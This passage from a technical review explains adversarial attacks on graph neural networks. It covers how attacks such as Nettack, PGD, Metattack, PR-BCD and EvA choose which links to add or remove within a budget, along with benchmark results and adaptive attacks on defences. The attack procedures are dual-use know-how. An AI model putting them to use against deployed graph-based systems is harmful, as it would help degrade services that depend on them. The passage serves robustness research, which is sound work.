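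Zhu and colleagues found that 65% of Nettack's successful attacks on the patent graph, and 50% on the Facebook network, linked the target to a node of a different true class. When they used the classes that the GCN predicted instead, the figure was 100% on both graphs. Some of the new neighbours shared the target's true class, but the model had already misclassified them. The effect of an added link depends on the class that the model assigns to the neighbour, so an attacker needs good predictions from a substitute model more than correct labels.

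*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also finds little sign of a reversal in practice. For a GCN, adding links within a class helped more than adding links between classes on both types of graph in the study.

### Why adding links hurts more than removing them

In the five-neighbour example, every neighbour scores +1, so deleting links leaves the average at +1 until no neighbours remain. Deletion can remove support for the right class, but it cannot add support for a wrong one.

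Deleting links becomes useful to an attacker when only the neighbours keep the prediction correct. Suppose the model adds the target's own score to the sum, and this score is −2 because the paper's text resembles another subject. The total is now 5 − 2 = 3. The attacker can flip the prediction by deleting four neighbours or by adding four that score −1 each. If the added neighbours score −3 each, two are still enough.

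The theorems of Zhu and colleagues do not account for this advantage of adding links. For changes to the target's own links, their proof keeps the divisor in the average fixed, so adding a link to a node of another class lowers the margin as much as removing a link to a node of the same class. In their experiment, however, 149 of Nettack's 150 successful one-link attacks on Cora added a link, as did all of those on the other four graphs. *AuditVotes* (2025) also reports that Nettack and a second attack add links more often than they remove them.

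Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on node embeddings, which first appeared in 2018, gave early evidence that added links can harm classification. On PolBlogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs, adding about 1,000 links, or 6% more, cut classification performance by more than 23%. The attack aimed to degrade the embeddings in general, so one aimed directly at classification might have done more damage. Removing links did less damage than adding them on this task, but more when the embeddings were used to predict missing links.

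In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN and, for every node, tried every possible change to one of its own links. Because the search was exhaustive, the results do not depend on how well an attack method chooses which link to change.

| Change to one link | Nodes flipped in Cora | Nodes flipped in Citeseer |
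|---|---|---|
| Adding | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Removing | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| Either | 79.6% | 84.7% |

The last row matches the first, so no node was vulnerable to deletion alone. One of the nodes whose prediction changed after a single added link had a degree of twelve, and every node within two links of it shared its class.

Newer results also show that adding links changes more predictions than deleting them, though the searches were less complete. Zhang, Khan and colleagues took 280 Cora papers that a GCN classified correctly and searched for a small set of link deletions that would change each prediction. They found one for 54 papers. GOttack, an attack that mostly adds links, flipped 225 with five changes each. Deletions changed the prediction for 76 of 220 papers that the GCN had misclassified, a higher share than among the correctly classified ones. That fits the arithmetic, since removing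 a neighbour has more effect where the neighbours disagree.

This is partly because an attacker can add far more links to a sparse graph than they can remove. With so many candidates, the attacker is likely to find a neighbour with an extreme score.

An average also has no protection against extreme scores. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* that a single outlier can distort a sum or mean by any amount. Statisticians measure this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can move a result arbitrarily far. For the mean of n neighbours it is 1/(n + 1), since one bad value added to n good ones is enough. Real features are finite, so one link cannot always flip a prediction, but Chen and colleagues' results show that it usually can.

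The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible. In the five-neighbour example, four added neighbours leave the median at +1, whether they score −3 or −300. A fifth at −3 brings it to −1, the midpoint between the two middle scores, and the prediction flips. With a median, the number of added neighbours therefore matters far more than their scores. Geisler and colleagues built a smooth function similar to the median into a graph network and report that it made the model three times as robust on Cora-ML. But a relative budget of 100% lets the attacker add as many neighbours as the target already has, which is enough to break the median's guarantee.

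## How attackers choose links within a budget

A directed graph with n nodes has about n² possible flips, one for each ordered pair of nodes. The attacker wants the set of at most Δ flips that does the most damage. In Cora-ML, there are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose five flips. An attacker who only adds in-links to a single target still has about 2 × 10¹⁵ sets of five. Nobody can try them all, so practical attacks search a small fraction of the sets and may miss the best one.

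### Adding one link at a time

The simplest search is greedy. The attacker rates every allowed flip, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, does this on their simplified GCN, which has class scores N²XW. Once W is trained, XW is a fixed table with one row of scores per node. The target's scores are a weighted sum of the rows for nodes within two links of it, and a flip changes only the weights in that sum.

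In each round, Nettack lists the flips that touch an attacker node and keep the distribution of degrees close to the original. It computes the target's margin after each flip and makes the one that leaves the lowest margin. Recomputing N² for every candidate would be slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. For link changes, the total work grows with Δ · a · n · t, where a is the number of attacker nodes and t is the number of nodes within two links of the target. Nettack can also change node features, but link changes moved the margin more.

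The scores are exact for the simplified linear model but may be inexact for the real model, which is nonlinear. A greedy search also never undoes a flip and can miss flips that only work together. For example, if the model takes the median over a node's five neighbours, the first four added links change nothing and the fifth changes the prediction, so a greedy attacker has no basis for choosing the first four.

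*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients instead of exact scores. Its attack, FGA, starts from a trained GCN and computes the derivative of the target's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. Because the graph is undirected, FGA averages the values for the two directions of each link. A positive value means that adding the link should raise the loss, and a negative one means that removing it should. Among the pairs where the change is possible, FGA flips the one with the largest absolute value, then computes the derivatives again.

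FGA ran much faster than Nettack on Cora, but it needs memory for all n² derivatives. Its main weakness is that a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a link's weight, while the attacker has to add or remove a whole link.

Ranking candidate links by their derivatives can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the attacker of a one-layer GCN has two possible new neighbours. The first has no links and scores −1, and the second has three links and scores −1.8. The GCN divides each neighbour's contribution by √d_v, where d_v is the neighbour's number of links plus one for the node itself. Leaving out terms that are the same for both, the derivatives are −1/√1 = −1.00 and −1.8/√4 = −0.90, so the first candidate ranks higher. But adding the link raises d_v by one. The actual contributions are −1/√2 = −0.71 and −1.8/√5 = −0.80, so the second candidate does more damage.

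Zügner and colleagues compared derivatives with actual changes in loss and found that the two sometimes had opposite signs. In their tests on the PolBlogs graph, a GCN classified 41% of targets correctly after a gradient attack and 6% after Nettack. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that the gradient attack FGA did better than Nettack. When both attacks could change up to 20 of the target's links in Cora, FGA fooled a GCN on every target and Nettack fooled it on 93%. Nettack had to preserve the degree distribution and FGA did not, which may explain part of the difference.

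### Adjusting all the links together

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method, to graphs. They give each possible flip a variable s between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no choice. The attack then has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and move all the variables a small step in the direction that does more damage.
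2. Project the variables back into the budget. If they add up to more than Δ, subtract the same number μ from each and cut off the results at 0 and 1, choosing μ so that the sum is Δ.
3. After many rounds of the first two steps, treat each s as a probability and draw several random sets of flips. Discard any set that exceeds the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

Suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step has produced the values 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. Subtracting μ = 0.45 and cutting off at zero gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to the budget of one. If each flip is drawn independently with these probabilities, the draw contains only the first flip 56% of the time, only the second 6%, neither 19% and both 19%. The attacker must discard draws that contain both because they exceed the budget. Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds and made 20 draws.

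Unlike a greedy search, PGD can assign weight to a link early on and remove it later. When Xu and colleagues allowed changes to 5% of the links in Cora, PGD raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy gradient attack. PGD still depends on gradients, and it optimises a graph with fractional links that cannot exist, so the loss may change once the final links are drawn. It also needs a variable for every link it could add or remove.

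### Allowing for retraining

A poisoning attack also has to account for how each flip affects the trained weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) treat the graph as something to optimise through training. Their attack, usually called Metattack, trains a substitute model on the current graph, then computes a meta-gradient that estimates how a small change to each link would affect the attack loss after retraining. As *DeepInsight* (2021) describes, the attack multiplies each meta-gradient by +1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, and makes the flip with the highest result. It then retrains the substitute and repeats these steps.

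The attacker needs the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the defender's weights. Each flip takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train the substitute model again and backpropagate through that training to all n² entries of the adjacency matrix. Because labels are scarce, one version of Metattack first trains the substitute on the clean graph and uses its predictions as labels for the unlabeled nodes. Effort spent on nodes with wrong predictions is wasted.

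Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, address this weakness with an attack called MetaDist. A "teacher" model, trained on the clean graph, gives each unlabelled node a probability for every class instead of a single label. A "student" model trains on the changed graph, and the attack searches for link flips that push the student's probabilities away from the teacher's. After each round, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's gradient to keep its predictions current as the graph changes.

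Peng and Xu allowed each attack to change 5% of the links in Cora-ML and then trained a new GCN on the changed graph. Its accuracy was 85.6% without an attack, 80.6% after Metattack and 73.8% after MetaDist. PGD did much less harm. One version reduced accuracy to 83.4%, and another, which used the common cross-entropy loss, had no effect. PGD had chosen its link changes for a model with fixed weights, and retraining gave the GCN new ones. Tests by Ngo and colleagues showed that retraining doesn't always weaken an attack.

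### Searching large graphs in blocks

FGA, PGD and Metattack all compute a value for every pair of nodes. Storing these values as a full matrix of single-precision numbers takes 36 megabytes for Cora-ML, 115 gigabytes for a graph of 169,000 arXiv papers and 24 terabytes for one of 2.4 million products. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports these sizes and proposes PR-BCD, an attack that runs PGD on a small random block of the possible flips.

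PR-BCD starts with b random candidate flips, all with probability zero, then takes a gradient step and projects the result, as in PGD. The projection typically sets many of the probabilities to zero, and PR-BCD replaces those candidates with new random ones. After a set number of rounds, it stops adding candidates, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining ones, and draws the final flips. Excluding the memory the model itself needs, memory use grows with b instead of n².

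On the arXiv graph, training a model and attacking it together took less than two minutes. On the products graph, changing about 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 60%, which is roughly the accuracy of a model that ignores links. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as much damage as ordinary PGD over a wide range of block sizes.

On a large graph, the attack never evaluates most of the possible link flips, so the block size and the number of rounds matter more. Like PGD, it also needs a model with usable gradients.

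### Evolving sets of links without gradients

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, avoid gradients altogether. EvA is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of possible solutions, combines the best and makes random changes. Each member of the population is a list of flips no longer than the budget. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Create random lists in which every flip touches at least one of the nodes under attack.
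2. Apply each list to the graph, run the model and measure its accuracy.
3. Choose parents by taking the most damaging list from each of several small random groups, and join parts of two parents to make a new list.
4. Replace a few flips in the new lists with random ones, avoiding new flips aimed at nodes that the model already misclassifies.
5. Return to the second step with the new population.

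The attacker needs only the model's predictions for each changed graph. The memory needed for the population grows with the population size times the link budget. However, the attack requires a very large number of predictions, which a real service might limit or detect.

EvA can find flips that work together because it tests whole sets of flips. Akhondzadeh and colleagues give examples in which two flips each reduce the loss on their own but increase it when made together, an effect that an attack can't detect from each flip's separate derivative. They report that EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack in their experiments, though the advantage varied. On a graph of Amazon photo products, changing 1% of the links left accuracy at 84.3% with PR-BCD and 80.4% with EvA. On a graph of Amazon computer products with a 5% budget, the figures were 66.9% and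 65.7%, a gap smaller than the reported spread.

On the arXiv graph, much of EvA's strength came from splitting the nodes into groups, giving each group part of the budget and attacking the groups one after another. With a 10% budget, this reduced accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 63.5% when EvA attacked all the nodes at once. Splitting the nodes also strengthened PR-BCD, but EvA still reduced accuracy more. EvA also gained more from extra computing power, as larger populations kept improving its results while larger blocks did little for PR-BCD.

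### Dividing a budget among many nodes

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can cause more errors by starting with the nodes that take the fewest links to flip from correctly classified to misclassified. Suppose the model correctly classifies six nodes, and flipping them takes 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 8 links. With a budget of ten links, an attacker who starts with the nodes that need the fewest can flip five, while one who starts with the node that needs eight can flip only three in total. Adding links to a node that the model already misclassifies doesn't add any errors.

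Geisler and colleagues prove that starting with the nodes that require the fewest links is optimal, assuming that attacks on different nodes do not affect each other and that the number of links a node requires depends only on its margin. The first assumption is reasonable for a small budget on a large graph. The second is a simplification because the number of links also depends on the node's degree.

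Gradient attacks don't plan this division explicitly. It follows from the loss function, because a node whose scores have a large effect on the loss attracts more flips. Peng and Xu measure this pull by adding up the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to a node's class scores. For two classes, the pull works out as follows:

| Loss | Correct class at 90% | Correct class at 60% | Correct class at 5% |
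|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Negative probability | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Tanh margin | 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL | 0.13 | 1.22 | 0.56 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, since multiplying every derivative in a row by the same number doesn't change their order. The last row assumes that MetaDist's teacher gives the correct class a probability of 95%.

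Cross-entropy, −log p for a correct class with probability p, is the usual loss for training classifiers. It gives the most weight to nodes with a low p, such as 5%, which the model already misclassifies. On PubMed, Geisler and colleagues found that an attack using cross-entropy used much of its budget on such nodes. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which is based on the margin, ignores misclassified nodes, but it gives as much weight to secure nodes, those classified correctly by a wide margin, as to nodes near the boundary. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on secure nodes without changing any of their predicted classes.

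One remedy is to apply cross-entropy only to nodes that the model still classifies correctly. In a greedy attack on PubMed, this roughly doubled the fall in accuracy. It hardly helped PGD, and Geisler and colleagues suggest this is because nodes can keep switching between correct and incorrect classifications. Once a node is misclassified, it no longer contributes to the loss, and the projection may then reduce the probabilities of the flips that caused the error, so the node can become correct again.

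The tanh-margin loss has its largest gradient at the decision boundary and a small gradient for nodes just beyond it. With the better losses, greedy search performed about as well as PGD. When the attacks changed 10% of the links in Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy fell to 64.1% under a greedy attack and 66.2% under PGD. When the same changes were applied to six defended models, PGD's changes lowered accuracy more on four of them.

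MetaDist uses the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Like the negative-probability loss from an earlier attack called GraD, it concentrates on uncertain nodes. But it still gives noticeable weight to nodes that are already misclassified, which makes the errors more confident and may make them harder for a defence to undo. Peng and Xu also attribute the improvement to larger gradients, but gradient size alone cannot explain it because the attack only uses gradients to rank the flips.

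Peng and Xu's attack, which uses reverse KL divergence and an updated teacher, left accuracy on Cora-ML at 73.8%. Accuracy after the attack was 78.6% when they switched to ordinary KL divergence, which favours nodes that are already misclassified, and 76.3% when they kept reverse KL but used a fixed teacher. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than updating the teacher.

EvA can use accuracy itself as its score instead of a substitute loss. This accounts for much of its improvement over an earlier genetic attack, which resembled EvA with cross-entropy as the score. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the earlier attack left accuracy at 78.9%. Switching the score to accuracy reduced this to 54.0%, and also avoiding nodes that were already misclassified reduced it to 53.0%.

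### Finding the smallest budget that works

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible with Δ links, while in a minimum-budget attack the goal is to change a particular prediction with as few links as possible. Xu and colleagues define an attack on links as finding the fewest changes that mislead the model, but their PGD algorithm uses a fixed budget.

An attacker who can search for the best links within a fixed budget can also look for the fewest links that change a prediction, by trying one link, then two, and so on until it changes. If the search is imperfect, the result is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If researchers knew the true minimum for every node, they could calculate accuracy under targeted attacks for any budget Δ as the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and that need more than Δ links to flip. A global attacker would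 also use these minimums to decide which nodes to attack first.

Chen, Wu and colleagues report the average number of links needed per target, counting an attack that still fails after 20 links as 20. When FGA changed only the target's own links, it needed an average of 3.2 to fool a GCN on Cora, and 6.6 for the 40 nodes with the most links. For the 40 best-connected blogs in PolBlogs, the average was 15.3, but the attack failed on 55% of them. The successful attacks used about 9.5 links on average, and the test doesn't show how many the other blogs would have needed.

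Akhondzadeh and colleagues raised the budget for each node from one link to ten in their Cora-ML test. PR-BCD did better with one link, and EvA did better with two or more. With ten links, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two, so a test with PR-BCD alone would have made 14 more nodes look safe than a test with EvA alone.

Accuracy cannot guide EvA in an attack on a single node, because the node is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so every failed set of links gets the same score. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore used the tanh margin, which shows whether a failed set moved the node closer to the decision boundary.

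### Attacking one direction at a time

Most of these attacks treat a link and its reverse as one choice. Nettack changes both of the link's entries in the adjacency matrix, FGA averages the derivatives for the two entries, and EvA's lists contain unordered pairs. A directed attack needs a separate choice for each direction.

Hou and colleagues do this for PGD by giving every ordered pair its own entry in P and multiplying the gradient by the mask M:

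P ← P − η (∇ℓ ⊙ M).

Here η is the step size and ℓ is an attack loss that falls as the attack succeeds. Under RDGA, which protects the target's out-links, the mask has zeros in the target's row, so that row of P stays at zero if it starts there, and the final draw can't include any of the target's out-links. The attacker then draws several sets of flips and keeps the most damaging one within the budget, as in ordinary PGD. The printed algorithm omits the projection step, but a working version needs it or an equivalent, since otherwise the entries of P may not be valid probabilities.

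The mask barely weakens the attack when the model symmetrises its input, because a new in-link then works as well as a new out-link. In a two-layer model that averages only over out-links, the derivative for a new in-link is zero unless the target already links to the node at the other end. The remaining useful derivatives are mostly in the rows of nodes that the target links to, so the same algorithm then produces indirect attacks.

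Link direction also matters when interpreting attacks on large graphs. Geisler and colleagues describe a version of PR-BCD that changes a single target's "incoming edges" in a model based on personalised PageRank, but their formula changes the target's row of the adjacency matrix. If that row holds the links leaving the target, these are the links that RDGA protects. On a directed graph of 111 million papers, this attack fooled the undefended model on around 90% of targets with a budget of 25% of the target's degree. An attacker limited to in-links might succeed much less often.

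The mask also works with greedy methods, by removing protected flips from the list of candidates. Hou and colleagues compared three attacks under RDGA on Cora-ML. They credit their version of FGA to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), by Mujkanovic and colleagues, so it may differ from the original. All three models use biased bidirectional random walk (BBRW) message passing, which can give out-links more weight than in-links. The SoftMedian model replaces the usual average with a smooth version of the median. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

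| Budget and attack | BBRW-GCN | BBRW-APPNP | BBRW-SoftMedian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, FGA | 84.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| 50%, Nettack | 88.0 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| 50%, PGD | 85.0 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| 100%, FGA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 92.0 |
| 100%, Nettack | 85.5 | 79.0 | 86.5 |
| 100%, PGD | 75.0 | 69.0 | 84.5 |

PGD was the strongest attack in five of the six comparisons. The exception was BBRW-GCN at a 50% budget, where FGA lowered accuracy by half a point more than PGD did. That difference amounts to one prediction out of 200 and is far smaller than the reported spread of about six points. Several of PGD's leads are also small, but on BBRW-APPNP at a 100% budget it beat the next-best attack by eight points.

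A weak search can make a model look more robust than it is. With a 100% budget, FGA left BBRW-SoftMedian's accuracy at 92.0%, the same as with no attack, while PGD lowered it to 84.5%. The comparison doesn't include an evolutionary search such as EvA, which might find more damaging links than PGD did. EvA could be adapted to RDGA by filling its lists with ordered pairs and leaving out the protected rows.

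## Accuracy loss when links are attacked without regard to direction

Most measurements of the damage from link changes come from attacks that treat a link and its reverse as one. The largest set of these measurements comes from a benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026, for which they trained models 453,461 times. Earlier studies had used different targets, data splits and model settings, so a new attack with a higher success rate might simply have had an easier test.

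### How the benchmark works

The benchmark compares six published attacks and one simple baseline on six graphs. Neighbours usually share a class in the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, but usually don't in Chameleon and Squirrel, whose nodes are Wikipedia pages. The sixth graph, ogbn-arxiv, contains the citations among 169,343 computer science papers.

For each random split of the nodes, Ngo and colleagues trained every model with many different settings (2,187 combinations for the GCN) and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out nodes of the clean graph. This tuning took 354,501 of the training runs. Anyone deploying a model would tune it similarly, but many earlier attack studies used fixed settings. Tuning raised or lowered the misclassification rate by about 5 percentage points on average. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally easier to attack.

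For every trained model, Ngo and colleagues then picked 50 targets that it classified correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten at random. Each attack changed one to five links for a single target, starting from the clean graph. They measured the results for both evasion and poisoning. The published attacks selected links using a substitute model, either a GCN or a simplified GCN, regardless of the model under attack.

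The results are misclassification rates, the share of targets that the model gets wrong after the attack. The model classified every target correctly before the attack, so the rates don't measure its accuracy on the whole graph.

### Results for undefended models

The table gives averages over the seven attacks, the undefended models, and both evasion and poisoning.

| Links changed per target | Graphs where neighbours usually share a class | Graphs where they usually don't |
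|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.78% | 33.96% |
| 5 | 52.21% | 46.86% |

The first injected link lowers accuracy more on the Wikipedia graphs, while the next four lower it more on the citation graphs. The Wikipedia averages cover fewer models because three of the eight combinations of model and graph exceeded the computing limit.

The averages also combine very different attacks. On Squirrel, one link chosen by PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 69.9% of targets, while one link chosen by Nettack did so for 1.9%. Nettack was the strongest attack overall on the citation graphs and one of the weakest on the Wikipedia graphs. Since an attacker can use whichever method works best, an average over attacks understates the risk. On Cora, with five links and retraining, the six published attacks made a GCN misclassify 58.5% to 65.1% of targets, compared with 34.7% for the baseline.

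The choice of model made a smaller difference. GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own representation separately from those of its neighbours, was the most resilient. Averaged over the three citation graphs and all five budgets, Nettack with retraining fooled it on 48.0% of targets, compared with 53.4% to 57.4% for the other models.

On ogbn-arxiv, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target to choose a single link, while SGA, which searches only the part of the graph around the target, took about half a second. The table shows misclassification rates under evasion, from a single split of the data.

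| Attack | GCN, 1 link | GCN, 5 links | GraphSAGE, 1 link | GraphSAGE, 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

A larger graph therefore gave a single paper little protection. With five links on the larger graph, SGA fooled the GCN about as often as on the three smaller citation graphs (54% to 61%), and it fooled GraphSAGE far more often than on Pubmed (36.5%).

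L1D-RND, the baseline, is close to random. For each change, it adds or removes a link with equal probability. To add one, it randomly samples nodes and links the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and removes the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest feature values. It needs no substitute model, labels or gradients.

Against undefended models on the citation graphs, L1D-RND ranked last. On Cora, one of its links fooled a GCN on 13.2% of targets, compared with 26.3% to 32.1% for the published attacks. A GCN gives little weight to a neighbour with many links, which may explain part of this gap. Against PNA, a model that pools neighbours in several ways, L1D-RND was the strongest of the seven attacks when limited to one link. It also beat PR-BCD on GraphSAGE in eight of ten comparisons on ogbn-arxiv. PR-BCD had chosen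 its links to fool a GCN, and they evidently transferred poorly to GraphSAGE.

### The effect of choosing different targets

Attack studies have commonly followed Nettack's original test, which uses the ten targets with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this leaves out well-connected nodes and makes graph networks look more fragile than they are. In their tests on the citation graphs, average misclassification rates for high-degree nodes ranged from 0.05 to 0.28 across the attacks, even though the models had no defence.

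A breakdown by degree shows how steep the decline is. It averages the results of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD on undefended models and doesn't separate the budgets.

| Target's degree | Misclassified in Cora | Misclassified in Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline isn't perfectly smooth. In Cora, the rate rises again to 47% at degree 12, though with a spread of 41 points.

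Selecting some targets by degree lowered the measured rates by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. The largest drop was almost 27 points, for PGD against a GCN on Pubmed.

Whether the older choice of targets "overstates" fragility depends on which nodes matter. Most papers in this version of Cora are poorly connected, with fewer than four neighbours on average, and a random sample reflects this. The ten best-connected targets make up a fifth of the benchmark's sample but well under 1% of Cora's nodes. The random sample is therefore the better guide for a typical paper, and the benchmark's averages may be too low for such a paper but too high for a hub, such as a celebrity's account or a large merchant. Rates broken down by degree show how fragile both kinds of node are, which a single average does not.

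Hubs lose most of their protection when the link budget is set relative to the target's degree. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of links needed to change a prediction usually grew in proportion to that degree.

Differences in set-up can affect results more than differences between attacks. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Nettack succeeded on 19.5% of targets on Cora with a budget of five. Ngo and colleagues, also using Cora, measured 63.7% for Nettack with five links against a GCN.

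### Defences against attacks computed on another model

Ngo and colleagues repeated the targeted attacks on defended models. The table gives average misclassification rates on the citation graphs, again combining evasion and poisoning. RUNG and GCORN took too long to run on Pubmed, so their averages cover only Cora and Citeseer.

| Defence | Main idea | 1 link | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | Cuts or weakens links between dissimilar nodes | 5.5% | 17.6% |
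| RUNG | Limits the influence of neighbours that differ greatly | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GCORN | Constrains the model's weight matrices | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| ElasticGNN | Tolerates large differences across a few links | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| GCN-GARNET | Rebuilds the graph from its main patterns | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes links between papers with few words in common | 24.8% | 50.9% |
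| RobustGCN | Represents each node as a probability distribution | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| No defence | Average of the undefended models | 27.8% | 52.2% |

GNNGuard's results differ greatly from those of the other defenses, and RobustGCN does no better than the undefended average. RUNG, GCORN, GRAND and ElasticGNN lower the rate by 4 to 9 points with one link and by 8 to 19 points with five.

GNNGuard relies on neighbours resembling each other. On Chameleon, where they often don't, it deleted every link in the graph. Its misclassification rate there was zero under all attacks and budgets, because changing links cannot affect a model that uses none. The rate counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't penalise a defence for losing accuracy on the clean graph, and a model no better than an MLP can have a rate of zero.

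L1D-RND, the near-random baseline, was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND on the citation graphs, it was the strongest in 26 of 30 cases. When a defence resists carefully optimised links but not nearly random ones, it is probably because the attacker optimised the links for another model. The low rates in the table show how well these defences withstand transferred attacks, but are much weaker evidence of how well they would withstand an attacker who knows the defence.

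### Testing defences with adaptive attacks

Researchers in computer vision met this problem first. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could easily get around ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues found that they could break seven of the nine image defences they studied. Yet almost none of the 49 published graph-network defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues later surveyed had faced an adaptive attack. Their paper gave the first systematic warning about the problem in graph learning.

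Before running any experiments, they selected seven well-known defences that covered the main approaches. They tuned each one to make it more robust, then designed an attack specifically for it. Many defences identify fake links by a property such as low similarity between the two nodes. An attacker who knows the property can search only among links that don't have it. A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop.

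Attacking SVD-GCN took Mujkanovic and colleagues three days. This defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph and filters out most of the links that Nettack adds. The approximation also gives unstable gradients, so an ordinary gradient attack performs poorly. For the search only, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a weight for each possible link, which estimates how much of that link would remain after filtering. The attack then favoured links to high-degree nodes. By changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML, it reduced accuracy to below 24%, far lower than the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph.

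To compare defences across budgets, the study plotted accuracy against the number of changed links and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole graph, it counted only the area above the accuracy of an MLP, because below that accuracy the defender would do better to discard the links. Adaptive attacks reduced this score by an average of 40% compared with transferred ones, which is a relative drop in the score, not a 40-point drop in accuracy.

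Almost half of the seven defences did worse than an undefended GCN that was also tuned, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. Only GRAND and a model that pools neighbours with a soft median kept some of their advantage, and only in some settings. GNNGuard, the clear winner in the 2026 benchmark, was also tested but kept none of its advantage.

Against undefended models, nearly all the best single changes add a link, but deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft-median model. GNNGuard is probably vulnerable to deletions because it can filter out suspicious new links but cannot restore genuine ones that the attacker has deleted.

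An adaptive attack can itself be weak. Ngo and colleagues ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD against two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found little difference from transferring links computed on a plain GCN. The adaptive attack sometimes did worse. With two links on Cora, it fooled RobustGCN on 49.3% of targets, compared with 58.0% for the transferred links. An attacker who knows the defended model could also try the transferred links, so the lower figure reflects a poor search. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed for this by testing each defence against the links found for every other defence and keeping the most damaging result.

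The criticism still applies to recent work. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes most existing defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks because these defences depend on specific properties of fake links. It cites a proposal by Li and colleagues to train a detector on links generated by attacks instead of relying on a hand-chosen property. This detector also needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, since an attacker can search for links that it misses.

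### Adaptive attacks on graph transformers

Newer models such as graph transformers are hard to test because the standard attacks don't run on them. In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, linked or not. The model uses the links indirectly, for instance through the distance between two nodes. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) built the first adaptive attacks for five graph transformers in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*.

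Gradient attacks rely on measuring the effect of a slightly stronger link, but models such as Graphormer accept only whole links. Graphormer looks up a separate learned value for each whole-number distance. Foth and colleagues gave a link with probability p a length of 1/p, so a certain link counts as one step and a link with probability one half counts as two. When a distance fell between two whole numbers, they interpolated between the two learned values. This substitute makes exactly the same predictions as Graphormer on any graph with only whole links, but also gives the attacker usable gradients.

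Their node classification test used CLUSTER, a collection of artificial graphs in which the model must sort nodes into six groups given one labelled node per group. The adaptive attacks were the strongest except at the smallest budgets, and most of the links they changed were attached to the labelled nodes. Random changes also did considerable damage, so part of the fragility comes from the task, which depends on six labelled nodes. At small budgets, the transformers stayed more accurate than the message-passing models, though they were also more accurate before any attack.

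Changing 2% of the links can halve accuracy, but that result comes from a different task, in which the model classified whole graphs of retweets as real or fake news and the attacker added nodes. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers on that task. On a third dataset, links transferred from a GCN reduced one transformer's accuracy more than links from an adaptive attack computed on the transformer itself.

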